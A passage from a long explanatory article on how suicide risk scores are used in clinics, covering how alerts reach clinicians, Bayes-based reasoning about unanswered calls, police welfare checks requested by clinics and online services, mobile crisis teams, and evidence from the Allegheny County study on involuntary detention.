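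Over three and a half months, the software flagged 161 of 4,789 visits. At 57 of these, the patient reported frequent thoughts of self-harm, and clinicians completed the Columbia scale at 54, as they should have done even without the flag. At another 75, the patient reported few or no such thoughts, and clinicians completed the scale at only 10. At the remaining 29, the patient left the PHQ-9 blank, and clinicians completed the scale at only one. The flag could have made a difference at these last 104 visits, where it led to at most 11 assessments.

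Part of the explanation is practical. Clinicians had to switch the flag on by hand, and some never did. Their training consisted of talks in team meetings and a printed card, and some didn't remember any training. Others struggled to fit the questions into a visit when the patient had come about something else.

But these clinicians used the Columbia scale 95% of the time when the PHQ-9 called for it, so they were able and willing to use it. Some may have seen the flag but believed the patient's denial on the form. If so, they dismissed the alert for the very patients it was meant to help. The study can't show how often this happened.

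### Sending the alert to a manager

*Predicting and Preventing Suicide at Entry to Mental Health Care* (Hsin, Papini and colleagues, 2026) describes Kaiser Permanente Northern California's workflow for intake visits, at which a clinician meets a patient by video to plan a new course of mental health care. A manager sees the flags for upcoming visits and alerts each patient's clinician, who makes a suicide risk assessment a priority at the visit. If the patient doesn't attend, the clinician phones them, and the workflow requires two more outreach attempts than usual.

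This arrangement takes up managers' time and shows the score to one more person. But a flag on a schedule can go unnoticed for months, and this way someone other than the treating clinician knows who was flagged and can check that the assessment took place.

The model scored 56,124 visits between October 2023 and April 2024. Hsin and colleagues leave the effects on care and suicide to future work, and measuring them will take time. HealthITAnalytics' *Machine learning predicts risk of suicide in patients initiating care* reported that about 0.17% of the region's intake appointments were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. At that rate, only about 95 of the scored visits would have been followed by an attempt in that period.

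The Northern California group prepared clinicians for surprising scores better than the Washington pilot did. In Washington, some clinicians lost confidence in the flag when patients with several past suicide attempts weren't flagged. The Northern California handbook describes two patients with high scores who denied suicidal thoughts, and gives examples of patients who may be in danger despite a low score. It also tells clinicians that their usual way of assessing patients hasn't changed.

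### What the alert should tell the clinician

Clinicians in Bentley's focus groups and the Washington pilot wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient. With logistic regression, the software can list the items in the record that added most to the score. The clinician may then notice that an overdose on the list belongs in another patient's record.

Such a list can also mislead, because an item's weight reflects how strongly it is associated with suicide attempts, not whether it causes them. Doctors often start a mood stabiliser when a patient is doing badly, so a new prescription can raise the score even if the drug is helping. A clinician who sees the prescription listed under "risk factors" might stop the drug. A better heading is "Items in the record that raised the score".

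The probability needs equally careful wording. A psychiatrist who sees "20 times the average risk" may hospitalize the patient, although 20 times a very small risk can still be small. "About 4 in 100 patients with similar records attempt suicide within 90 days" is less alarming and more informative.

In the imagined clinic, the alert would appear once, when the clinician opens the record at the start of the visit. The clinician could start the assessment, enter the date of a recent one, or name a colleague to do it. The Columbia form would open in the same window and save the answers to the notes. If the notes contained no assessment by the end of the day, the patient would go on the nurse's worklist, so the clinician couldn't close the case just by clicking a button.

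### What happens after the assessment

Stumbo and colleagues designed a trial to test whether prompting clinicians to assess patients prevents suicide attempts. If the model flags a patient who skips or refuses the PHQ-9, or denies thoughts of self-harm, the clinician should go on to the Columbia scale as if the patient had reported such thoughts.

The protocol leaves treatment to the clinician because patients and clinicians feared that risk models would lead to coercion. That fear and clinicians' worry about liability can reinforce each other. A clinician who fears blame may be quicker to send a patient to hospital, and a patient who expects to be sent there will say less, which makes the assessment less reliable.

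Leaving treatment open makes the results harder to interpret. If attempts don't fall, the assessments may have identified the wrong people, or the clinicians may have had nothing effective to offer. The researchers can partly separate these explanations because they also count completed assessments, safety plans and follow-up visits.

The researchers expected the trial to include more than 50 clinics and about 395,000 patients at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, HealthPartners and Henry Ford Health in Detroit. They planned for a good chance of detecting a fall of 1.5 percentage points in suicide attempts, but they expected only 0.6% of patients to attempt suicide within 90 days. A fall that large is possible only among flagged patients, whose rate is much higher. Even a trial this large could miss a smaller benefit. Tundra Space's *Evaluating Effectiveness and Implementation of a Risk Model for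 Suicide Prevention*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives January 2026 as the completion date. The team does not appear to have published any results yet.

### Whether the clinician can cancel the alert

Hsin and colleagues compare the ways of combining a risk score with other checks to switches in an electrical circuit. Current flows through parallel switches if either is on, but through switches in series only if both are on. Their score works in parallel with the PHQ-9, because either can trigger an assessment. It works in series with the clinician, who may assess the patient after an alert, find nothing wrong and conclude that the patient needs nothing more.

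Having a clinician assess the patients flagged by a score makes sense if the score and the clinician's judgment are both imperfect measures of the same risk. Software can easily score every patient, and clinicians can then spend their time on the flagged patients and correct the model's mistakes.

The score and the clinician may detect different kinds of risk. A score based on years of records may be better at finding patients who are in danger for months, while a clinician may be better at noticing that someone is desperate today. The score may also work best for patients with a long psychiatric history, and the clinician for those without one. In these cases, a reassuring result from one is weak evidence against the risk that the other has found, so either should be enough to prompt help.

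A health system could find out which description fits by following patients whose scores disagree with their clinicians' judgement. If the score and the clinician measure the same risk, these patients should attempt suicide less often than patients rated high-risk by both. If patients with high scores and reassuring interviews attempt suicide just as often, the score reflects risk that the interviews missed. This comparison would require clinicians to record their own judgement of risk in a standard form, which few do routinely.

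*Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (2026) compared the two arrangements, using a short screening questionnaire in place of a clinician's judgement. The data came from 26,896 visits to an emergency department serving an American Indian community. A suicide attempt or death followed 102 of these visits within 90 days.

| What flags the patient | Share of visits before an attempt or death that it flags | Positive predictive value |
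|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire alone | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Score in the top 5% | 42.9% | 3.5% |
| Either one (in parallel) | 47.8% | 2.7% |
| Both (in series) | 12.9% | 5.0% |

Requiring both signals nearly doubled the predictive value compared with accepting either one, but it missed 87% of the visits that came before an attempt or death. These percentages are imprecise because only 55 patients attempted or died by suicide. The questionnaire may also work poorly in this community, where nobody has validated it. Even so, the study gives a good ethical reason not to let a low score prevent screening, since staff can't ignore a patient who says she wants to die. The paper proposes using the model to recheck patients who screen negative and to catch those staff never screened.

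A clinician's interview should be better than a four-question form, but its quality varies. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a study of about 90,000 patients whose risk clinicians had rated from minimal to high. Given one outpatient who attempted suicide within 90 days and one who didn't, the clinicians' ratings put the first higher about 77% of the time. In emergency departments the figure was 60%, not much better than chance. A model that used the 87 items the clinicians had recorded in those assessments reached 87% for outpatients and 76% in emergency departments, so the interviews had collected useful information that the clinicians' overall ratings didn't fully reflect. As with REACH VET, help for the patients rated high-risk may have made the ratings look less accurate than they were.

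### One patient, two arrangements

A patient at the imagined clinic has a 4% predicted chance of attempting suicide within 90 days. She answers "not at all" on the PHQ-9. Because of the alert, her psychologist still asks about suicidal thoughts, and she says she has none and is looking forward to a new job.

If the score and the psychologist work in series, the psychologist closes the alert and the clinic next contacts the patient at a routine visit in six weeks. If they work in parallel, the score still prompts a nurse to call the patient next week, in addition to that visit.

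The better choice depends on how often patients who will attempt suicide give interviews like hers. Suppose 60% of them do, compared with 90% of other patients. Bayes' rule gives:

odds after the interview = (0.04 / 0.96) × (0.60 / 0.90) = 0.028

This is a probability of 2.7%. The interview lowered her estimated risk, but it is still above the clinic's 2% threshold for a phone call. If only 30% of patients who will attempt suicide could give such a reassuring interview, her probability would fall to 1.4%, and the psychologist would be right to cancel the call. Her probability would equal the threshold if that share were about 44%.

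The emergency department's questionnaire fell far short of that standard, because patients screened negative at 82% of the visits that preceded an attempt or death. A psychologist who knows the patient should do better, though researchers have rarely measured how much an interview adds once a score has flagged someone.

The same patient might have a low score but tell the receptionist that she can't go on. If only flagged patients are assessed, nobody asks her anything more. If the score is used in parallel with other reasons for an assessment, what she said is enough for a clinician to see her that day.

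### A rule that treats support and coercion differently

The clinic could use different arrangements for different actions. Either the score or the clinician could prompt supportive contact, and the clinician could block any coercive action. If an interview reassured the clinician, the clinic would not use force, but the nurse would still make a call prompted by the score.

The thresholds support this rule. After the interview, the patient's 2.7% risk is above the threshold for a call and far below the 60% threshold for detention. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) concludes that neither clinical judgement nor artificial intelligence predicts suicidal behaviour accurately enough, which is a reason not to let either rule out help.

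A psychologist who has treated this patient for two years may reasonably object that software is overruling her. She may also be right that the call will do harm. The managers Hsin's group interviewed said that frequent phone contact can keep some patients from learning to cope with distress, and that an unwanted offer can damage trust. The clinic should therefore let the psychologist end the contact after a second conversation on another day, if she gives a written reason.

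The patient may also feel that nobody believed her. The psychologist can prevent this by telling the patient during the visit that she believes her, that the clinic calls everyone with a similar record, and that the patient can say no. If the call comes without warning a week after the patient said she was fine, she may be less open next time.

Alerts that clinicians can't cancel could also fill the nurses' worklist, so the clinic's limit on repeat calls should apply here too.

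The block on coercion has to be firmer. If the psychologist has assessed the patient and found no grounds for force, a manager can't send the police just because the score is still high. The psychologist's decision holds until the clinic learns something new about the patient. For example, if the patient's sister rings that evening to say she has found a goodbye letter, a clinician has to assess the patient again.

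## When the patient cannot be reached

A nurse at the imagined clinic calls a patient who missed his visit that morning, and he doesn't answer. She leaves a message without any details and tries again at four, but he still doesn't answer. Her shift ends at five, and she knows that if he dies tonight, people will ask why she went home. The only action left that doesn't need his cooperation is asking the police to visit him.

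A supportive programme can easily turn coercive at this point. The nurse has learned almost nothing new about the patient since the morning, but now feels she must do something. Many people who work with patients in crisis are wary of the police. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* cites interviews with social service providers in Chicago, most of whom would call 911, the US emergency number, only as a last resort. But by five o'clock, a nurse who has made all her calls may think she has no other option left.

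### A chatbot with clinicians on call

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) described what happened after users of Sona, a mental health chatbot, didn't answer calls. Its listed affiliations include a company, Digital Therapeutics, Inc., so readers shouldn't treat it as an independent evaluation. The study recruited US adults online. In April 2026, 624 people completed the first questionnaire, and another 650 did in July. All had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

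The protocol ran in this order:

1. The app told users that a clinician might contact them if their answers raised safety concerns.
2. Users filled in the PHQ-9. Any answer above "not at all" on the self-harm item triggered an alert. In the second phase, a language model also read each finished conversation and could trigger one.
3. After a worrying answer on the form, the user saw a message with the number of a crisis line, and the clinical team got a notification.
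4. The first clinician to take the case marked it with an emoji of a pair of eyes, so that colleagues knew, and phoned the user.
5. The clinician asked the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. A "yes" to any of them led to a fifth, about thoughts of suicide right now, and to a fuller assessment and a safety plan if needed.
6. If nobody answered, the clinician emailed crisis resources and made up to three more calls over three days. The second phase added text messages.
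7. If the user was having suicidal thoughts at that moment, the clinician tried to keep the user on the phone while a colleague called the user's emergency contact. The clinician could also arrange transport to an emergency department.

The protocol also let clinicians request a welfare check if a user's ASQ result indicated acute risk and they couldn't reach the user or otherwise confirm that the user was safe.

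Most people didn't respond to outreach, even though the language model detected risk accurately and clinicians began outreach about 11 minutes after an alert, on average. In a separate test on conversations labelled by clinical experts, the model flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 that contained no sign of a crisis.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one alert | 81 | 172 |
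| Reached by a clinician | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Never reached | 56 | 99 |
| Completed the ASQ | 22 | 53 |
| At acute risk | 0 | 1 |

Texting probably helped in phase 2, when 58 of the 98 successful contacts were by phone, 28 by text and 5 by email, with no method recorded for the rest. Email also did badly in phase 1, when only 2 of 56 recipients replied. But the two phases had different participants, so texting may not explain the whole improvement.

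The 53 people in phase 2 completed 71 assessments, one of which found someone at acute risk. This person had triggered an alert at the start of the study and hadn't responded to calls, emails or texts. Thirty days later, the follow-up questionnaire triggered another alert. The person didn't answer the phone but replied to texts, and reported current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The person declined a fuller assessment and a safety plan. The clinician sent crisis resources and tried without success to reach the emergency contact.

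The clinician judged that the danger might be imminent and asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check. The service coordinated with the local police, who went to see the person. The person denied any intention to die, received information about local services, and was not taken to hospital. The county service followed up.

This decision followed Simon's principle, because a clinician made it based on what the person had just disclosed. But the police came even though the clinician had called a mental health service.

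The protocol was more cautious about people who didn't answer. They got emailed resources and more calls, and an unanswered call could lead to a welfare check only if they had already screened at acute risk on the ASQ. Without that condition, the protocol could have sent somebody to the homes of all 155 people whom clinicians never reached. Only one of the 365 alerts in the study led to a call to emergency services. Of the 75 people who completed the ASQ, one was at acute risk. At that rate, about 2 of the 155 would have been, and even at the top of the 95% confidence interval (7.2%), only about 11. Nobody knows whether the people who never responded were in more danger than those who did.

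In phase 1, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached kept talking to the chatbot after the alert. The app could therefore have passed on a message, and Glasner and colleagues suggest testing chatbot prompts for this purpose. They also point out that continued use doesn't mean these people were safe. A clinic can look for similar signs of activity, such as a prescription the patient collected yesterday.

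### How much an unanswered call means

A missed call seems like evidence of danger, and Bayes' rule gives a limit on how strong it can be. Suppose the patient has a 4% predicted chance of attempting suicide within 90 days. Suppose also that 60% of patients who won't attempt suicide leave such calls unanswered, which is close to the share of people the Sona clinicians failed to reach. Even if every patient who will attempt suicide fails to answer, the likelihood ratio is only 1 / 0.60, or 1.67:

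odds after the missed call = (0.04 / 0.96) × 1.67 = 0.069

This is a probability of 6.5%, far below the imagined clinic's 25% threshold for a welfare check. When most people don't answer, a failure to answer can't be strong evidence that a particular patient is in danger.

The result is different for a patient who picks up 19 times out of 20. If half of such patients would stop answering before an attempt, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.05, or 10, and the probability rises to 29%. That is a good reason for the clinic to try harder the same day and to call the person he has named as his contact, who may know of a harmless explanation, such as a flight. A welfare check is harder to justify than it looks on paper, because the inputs are guesses and the probability covers 90 days, while the officers would be at the door for perhaps half an hour.

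### Welfare checks that online services request

Online services have more experience than clinics of sending the police to people they can't see. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), Facebook reported more than 100 checks in a month on people whose posts its software had flagged as worrying. Facebook (2018) put the total at over 1,000 and said that a trained employee reviews each post before anyone contacts the authorities. Meta, Facebook's parent company, made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026).

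Meta gave no figures for what the responders found. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) had reported that the company wouldn't say how many of the 3,500 checks made by then were real emergencies. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can work out the positive predictive value of a referral, let alone whether the visits prevented deaths.

Crisis Text Line, a US service whose volunteers counsel people by text, has published more. By 2018 it had sent responders to users' homes over 11,500 times, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018). Crisis Text Line (2020) gave a rate of about 28 people a day, or roughly 10,000 a year. In the service's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), 3% of conversations involved imminent risk, which it defines as suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to the means and an intention to act soon. Counsellors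 calmed 69% of those crises during the conversation and requested emergency services for the others. These figures don't cover what happened after responders arrived.

A check can go wrong even when someone who knows the person asked for it. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes how Alicia Raimundo posted song lyrics on Facebook while staying in a New York hotel, and an acquaintance reported the post. Police officers came to her room, took away her sharp objects and stayed for two hours, though she wasn't struggling that day.

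Some visits end in police shootings. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public reports of US police shootings from 2015 to 2020. It found 2,454 people whom police had shot in incidents involving mental illness, suicidal behaviour or substance use. Of these people, 67% died. The police had come for a wellbeing check in 91 cases and were responding to a suicidal or behavioural health crisis in 563. A clinician or other civilian responder was present at 1% of the shootings. *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024) found that shootings linked to wellbeing checks were among the most often fatal.

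Those 91 shootings came from welfare checks of every kind, and nothing links them specifically to online services. Nobody has a national count of welfare checks, so the risk of a shooting on a single visit is unknown, though it is probably very small. The data also leave out less extreme harms, such as officers handcuffing or frightening people. Marks also warned that officers can enter a home without a warrant and that a visit can increase the risk of suicide. People interviewed for *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* described police who ranged from hostile to kind. Officers beat and handcuffed one interviewee, but on another occasion two officers simply talked to that person.

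AI chatbot companies are now deciding whether to contact the police or people the user knows. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. OpenAI later started alerting parents of teenagers in acute distress, but it still faces the same problem as the nurse. *Introducing parental controls* said the company was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

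For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another approach. A user can name one adult, who must accept the role. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and trained staff aim to review the case within an hour. The contact then gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting a check-in, without any of the conversation. The weakness is that the user must have set it up beforehand. When NPR (2026) looked for the feature, a new user never saw it mentioned, and ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

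Meta has gone further towards contacting emergency services. Its staff review flagged chats between teenagers and its chatbot before alerting parents who supervise the account, and they send the alert if the teenager's intent is unclear. In July 2026 Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services about users of any age who seem at imminent risk. This is a serious decision because chatbot companies have so many users. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Sending the police to one in a thousand of them would mean about 52,000 visits a year.

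### Crisis teams without police

A clinic may be able to send a mobile crisis team instead of a police officer. Many US cities and counties have these teams, which usually pair a mental health worker with a medic or a second counsellor. In Washington State, Crisis Connections' *2025 & Early 2026 Impact Reports* (2026) records 6,129 dispatches of such teams in 2025.

The teams' safety record is encouraging. The Marshall Project (2024) reported that teams in Eugene and Albuquerque asked for police backup on about 1% of calls, and that experts knew of no major injury to a responder. In Boulder, Colorado, a team made 246 visits in its first full year, and more than half ended with the person staying safely in the community, according to the City of Boulder's *2024-2025 Statistical Report*.

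But dispatchers choose which calls these teams get, and they usually send the police to the more dangerous ones. Boulder's rules were so strict that its paramedics didn't have enough to do. A direct comparison with police visits would therefore make the civilian teams look better than they are. *Restructuring Crisis Response Programs as Civilian-Led*, a research review, found too few studies to combine their results. *What is the Best Response?* (Ba, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes causal evidence as scarce. A study of Denver's team measured reported offences, but Arnold Ventures' *Alternative Crisis Response* cautions that a simultaneous rise in serious crime may have distorted the result. None of this research shows that sending a civilian team prevents more suicides than sending the police. The case for sending a civilian team is that its members know how to talk to someone in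 crisis and don't carry guns.

The availability of civilian teams is a bigger obstacle. In ABC11's *Durham's HEART program shows major drop in crime reports since inception*, the head of the programme in Durham, North Carolina, said it doesn't operate overnight and can't get to every suitable call even during working hours. Some states also require police officers to respond to every 911 call, according to Arnold Ventures' policy brief *Alternative Crisis Response* (2026). A clinic should find out in advance which number reaches a civilian team, when the team works and whether police come with it.

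### A written rule

A nurse who can't reach a patient at the end of the day should have a schedule to follow that was set in advance. The one below is for a patient whose risk score is above the threshold for a call, who has missed a visit without notice, and who has given no sign of immediate danger. No trial has compared schedules like this, so the times in it are based on judgement.

| When | Who acts | What they do |
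|---|---|---|
| Same day | Nurse | Calls twice, some hours apart, and sends a text that asks for a reply and mentions nothing about health |
| Next working day | Nurse | Calls again, and checks the record for any later contact with a pharmacy, ward or other clinic |
| Next working day | Treating clinician | Reads the notes and calls the person the patient has named, if the patient agreed to this |
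| Third working day | A clinician the patient knows | Calls, then visits the patient at home if the patient has agreed to home visits |
| Second week | Treating clinician | Sends a friendly letter with a new appointment and decides with a colleague how to keep trying |

A welfare check is justified only if someone has learned something that points to danger now. For example, the patient may have told a friend that he has a plan for tonight, his sister may have found a goodbye letter, or a call may have broken off while he was describing what he meant to do. A high score, a missed visit and an unanswered phone are not enough, even together. A past suicide attempt is not enough either, because the score already includes it.

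The senior clinician on duty decides whether a visit is justified, after hearing from the nurse and, if possible, from the clinician who treats the patient. The record must name the fact that justified the visit. If the only reason they can record is "unable to contact", the visit does not go ahead. There must be a deputy for nights and weekends, because 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations with Sona came at weekends, outside staffed hours.

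**Whom to send.** The first choice is a mobile crisis team, and the second is an officer with a clinician, where the area has such a service. The police go alone only if nobody else can arrive in time or there is a specific threat to others. The caller should tell the dispatcher what the patient said, whether he is known to have a weapon and what tends to calm him. The caller should not mention the score, since "high risk" could make officers expect a fight.

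**What patients should know in advance.** At the first visit, a clinician explains how the clinic will try to reach the patient and when it would send someone. The patient chooses a preferred channel and a contact, and can name relatives whom the clinic must never call. A long form is a poor substitute for this conversation. Some Sona users remembered the notice in the app but were still surprised when the clinician called. One wanted a separate page at sign-up, and another was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts to a stranger on the phone.

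Glasner and colleagues suspect that the warning led some users to hide suicidal thoughts or avoid the clinicians' calls, and patients who already fear coercion may do the same at a clinic. A narrow rule makes the warning less frightening, because the clinician can honestly say that missing a call will never bring the police.

The day after any welfare check, a clinician should call the patient to explain the decision and ask what happened. The clinic should record who came, what they found, whether anyone used force and whether the patient returned to treatment. Facebook has requested checks since at least 2017 without publishing such data, but even a small clinic could collect it.

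### When waiting could cost a life

The best argument against this rule is that some patients can't wait three days. Meta's *Suicide prevention* says "Speed is critical." A person may attempt suicide within minutes of deciding to, and an unnecessary police visit is usually easier to recover from than an attempt. The case of the Sona user at acute risk seems to support this argument, because clinicians couldn't reach this person at the start of the study, and a month later the person had a concrete plan.

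When somebody knows of a danger, the rule lets staff escalate immediately, without finishing the schedule. If the patient's sister rings about a goodbye letter, the nurse tries the patient's phone once while a colleague gets the senior clinician, so help can be on its way within minutes. Any member of staff who learns that a suicide attempt is under way calls an ambulance without asking anyone first.

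The clinic will miss some patients who are in danger but have given no sign of it, and it should admit this. Police sent to everyone who doesn't answer would find very few of them. If 1,000 patients don't answer and each has the 6.5% probability calculated above, about 65 will attempt suicide over 90 days, which is less than one a day if the attempts are evenly spread. Visiting all 1,000 this evening would therefore reach about one person who was going to make an attempt in the next 24 hours. If the danger were ten times as high on the day of a missed appointment, the police would reach about seven.

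The officers would also have to recognise those seven. The Sona user had disclosed a plan to a clinician by text, but denied any intention to die when the police visited. Officers would have even less information about a patient who has disclosed nothing.

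## Detention, restraint and forced treatment

A crisis team finds the patient who missed his visit and persuades him to come to an emergency department. He is tired and angry and wants to go home. The doctor on duty knows the patient's risk score is high and has to decide whether to keep him in hospital against his will.

Under the imagined clinic's rules, the doctor's examination must produce findings that would justify detention even without the score. The law in Pennsylvania and in England and Wales already requires something close to this.

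### What a doctor has to find

In Pennsylvania, section 302 of the Mental Health Procedures Act governs emergency detention. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes how it works in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. A relative or neighbour who has seen or heard something worrying calls a public hotline, and an official decides whether the account justifies an examination. Doctors and police officers can skip this step. Police then take the person to an emergency department, so force can begin before any doctor has seen the patient. A physician there talks to the patient and to whoever reported the concern.

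In England and Wales, section 2 of the Mental Health Act 1983 allows detention for assessment, and section 3 allows it for treatment. Two doctors must examine the patient in person. An approved mental health professional, usually a social worker, also interviews the patient and normally makes the application for detention.

| | Pennsylvania, section 302 | England and Wales, section 2 | England and Wales, section 3 |
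|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | One physician of any specialty, within two hours of arrival | Two doctors, at least one with approved experience of mental disorder | The same |
| What they must find | The patient is a danger to themselves or others now, because of mental illness | A mental disorder that warrants detention for assessment, and a need to protect the patient's health or safety or other people | A mental disorder that makes hospital treatment appropriate, a need for that treatment that only detention can meet, and suitable treatment available |
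| How long | Up to 5 days | Up to 28 days | Up to 6 months, renewable |
| Who reviews | A county court, if the hospital wants more time | An independent tribunal, if the patient applies | An independent tribunal, on application or by automatic referral |

The UK Parliament has since made the test for detention stricter, but the new test is not yet in force. The new Act became law on 18 December 2025, according to Hempsons' *The Mental Health Act 2025*. Under both sections, doctors will need evidence that the patient or someone else may come to serious harm, and section 3 will also require a clear therapeutic benefit, according to NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts. The *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025) also requires doctors to consider how likely the harm is and how soon it would happen. Camden Council in London tells its staff to keep following the 1983 Act and doesn't expect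 substantial changes before 2027.

A risk score can't show that any of these tests is met. Software computed the patient's 4% score from last night's records, so the score would be the same whether he was now calm, drunk or describing a plan to kill himself. The 4% describes patients with similar records, but the doctor has to find out whether this patient has a mental disorder, what he intends to do tonight and whether he would accept help.

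In *The Digital Turn in Mental Health and Disability Law*, Gooding and Maker (2024) discuss the common objection that an assessor using group data can place someone in a high-risk group but can't tell where in that group the person lies. This objection is easy to overstate. Doctors also learn from groups of earlier patients, and a 4% risk is useful information about someone nobody has examined yet, though it becomes less useful once a doctor can ask the person directly.

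A risk score can be relevant to detention in principle, because "danger" is itself a prediction and the 2025 Act will make likelihood an explicit part of the test. But a 90-day probability doesn't show how soon the harm would come or whether detention would help. US courts have also been wary of treating membership of a group as proof of danger. *Holding the Guardrails on Involuntary Commitment* (Coleman, 2024) cites an appeals court in Washington State that found a law on committing alcoholics unconstitutionally broad because it didn't limit commitment to those at substantial risk.

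Forced treatment can require a separate court finding. In Quebec, a psychiatrist seeking to treat a patient who refuses must show the Superior Court that the patient lacks the capacity to decide and urgently needs the treatment (Hudon, 2025, *A hybrid fuzzy logic–Random Forest model to predict psychiatric treatment order outcomes*). The patient can contest the application. A suicide risk score doesn't show whether a patient has capacity, because someone at high risk may fully understand a treatment and still not want it.

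Restraint is different because ward staff may have only seconds to act. If a patient swings a chair at someone, the staff present can't wait for a doctor. They have to respond to what he is doing, stop as soon as the danger passes and have a clinician examine him soon afterwards. A high risk score for violence is not a reason to hold down a patient who is lying quietly in bed.

### The Allegheny County study

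Researchers cannot easily find out whether detention helps, because a trial that detained people at random would be unethical. Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026) reports that people whose first treatment was involuntary were doing less well five years later, but they may have been more ill to begin with.

Emanuel and her co-authors relied instead on how Allegheny County's emergency departments assign patients. A physician who finishes a case takes the most urgent patient waiting, so which physician a patient gets is largely a matter of chance. Detention rates varied widely among the 424 physicians in the study. One detained only 11% of the patients examined, while 46 detained every patient they examined. One co-author, Pim Welle, is chief data scientist at the county's human services department.

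Suppose that on the same shift a lenient physician would detain 65 of every 100 patients and a strict one would detain 90. Chance gives them similar patients, so any difference in later deaths should come from the 25 whom only the strict physician detains:

effect of detention = difference in outcomes / difference in detention rates

If the strict physician's patients have a death rate 0.25 percentage points higher, the effect on those 25 is 0.25 / 0.25, or 1 percentage point. Economists call this an instrumental variable design. The physician's strictness works like a coin toss that determines whether some patients are detained.

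Emanuel and colleagues applied it to 16,630 examinations between June 2014 and the end of 2023. They estimated each physician's strictness from that physician's other cases, and compared it only with that of colleagues who worked in the same hospital at the same times. When a physician's tendency to detain was 10 points higher, the patient's chance of detention rose by 8.3 points and the chance of death by suicide or overdose by about 0.08 points. Dividing 0.08 by 0.083 gives an effect of about 1 percentage point. (One sentence in the paper puts the rise in deaths at 0.98 points instead of 0.08, but the results table doesn't support that.)

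The table gives the results for three months after the examination. The 95% confidence intervals follow from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | If released | If detained | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) |

Detention therefore nearly doubled both dangers it is meant to prevent, though the intervals are wide and the true increases could be much smaller or larger. An ordinary comparison of detained and released patients found no significant difference in either outcome.

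These results apply only to judgement-call cases, patients whom some physicians would detain and others would release. These patients made up about 43% of the people examined. The study can't show how detention affects patients whom every physician would detain, and the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”* warns against concluding that all detention does more harm than good.

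Detention cut earnings by about $1,100 in the next quarter and seemed to push some people into homeless shelters for the first time. It didn't lead to more outpatient care afterwards. Lost work can't fully explain the rise in deaths, because deaths also rose among patients held for five days or less, whose earnings didn't fall significantly.

The study has other limits that matter when applying it elsewhere. It covers only first examinations of adults under 65 in one county. Physicians there detained 78% of the people they examined, a high rate, perhaps partly because a man with a mental illness had shot nine people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Where doctors detain fewer people, the borderline patients are probably more ill and might benefit from detention. The outcome also combines suicides with overdoses, so the rise in suicides alone is unknown. The study didn't involve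 risk scores. Family, police and medical staff had referred most of the patients because of something they had seen or heard.

### Objections and replies

The writer Freddie deBoer, who credits a stay in a psychiatric hospital with saving his life, wanted the paper retracted. He argued in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* that detained patients had done worse because they were sicker. In the study's data, 45% of detained patients with known diagnoses had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of those released. In *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, Welle replied that the whole study was designed to deal with this problem. He is right, because the study compares patients who happened to see stricter physicians with patients who happened to see more lenient ones, whether or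 not those physicians detained them.

That reply works only if chance decided which doctor each patient saw. deBoer suggested that a triage nurse might steer some patients to particular doctors, or that a doctor might time a lunch break to avoid a patient. The researchers had left out children, older people and repeat patients, for whom hospitals sometimes choose the doctor. They also compared strict physicians' patients with other physicians' patients on characteristics such as age, sex, past charges and reason for referral, and found no significant difference. The patients may still have differed in ways the records don't show, such as how agitated they were on arrival.

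deBoer also doubted that physicians can be ranked by strictness, since one may worry more about suicide and another about aggression. Physicians who were strict with one group of patients tended to be strict with other groups too, which makes this less of a problem. He noted as well that deaths were rare. Welle answered that the results were statistically significant despite this, but rare outcomes are still the reason why the intervals are so wide.

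The hardest objection to answer is that physicians influence patients in ways other than detaining them. The researchers point out that different doctors treat patients on the ward. That answers the objection for detained patients but not for released ones, who depend on the advice and referrals they get in the emergency department. If lenient physicians are also better at sending people home safely, the study attributes some deaths to detention that were due to poor advice. The researchers accept that they can't test this directly. Even then, patients who happened to get a stricter physician would still have done worse.

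The study is good evidence that physicians in Allegheny County detained too many people in doubtful cases. Researchers need to repeat it in a place that detains fewer people.

### When clinicians disagree

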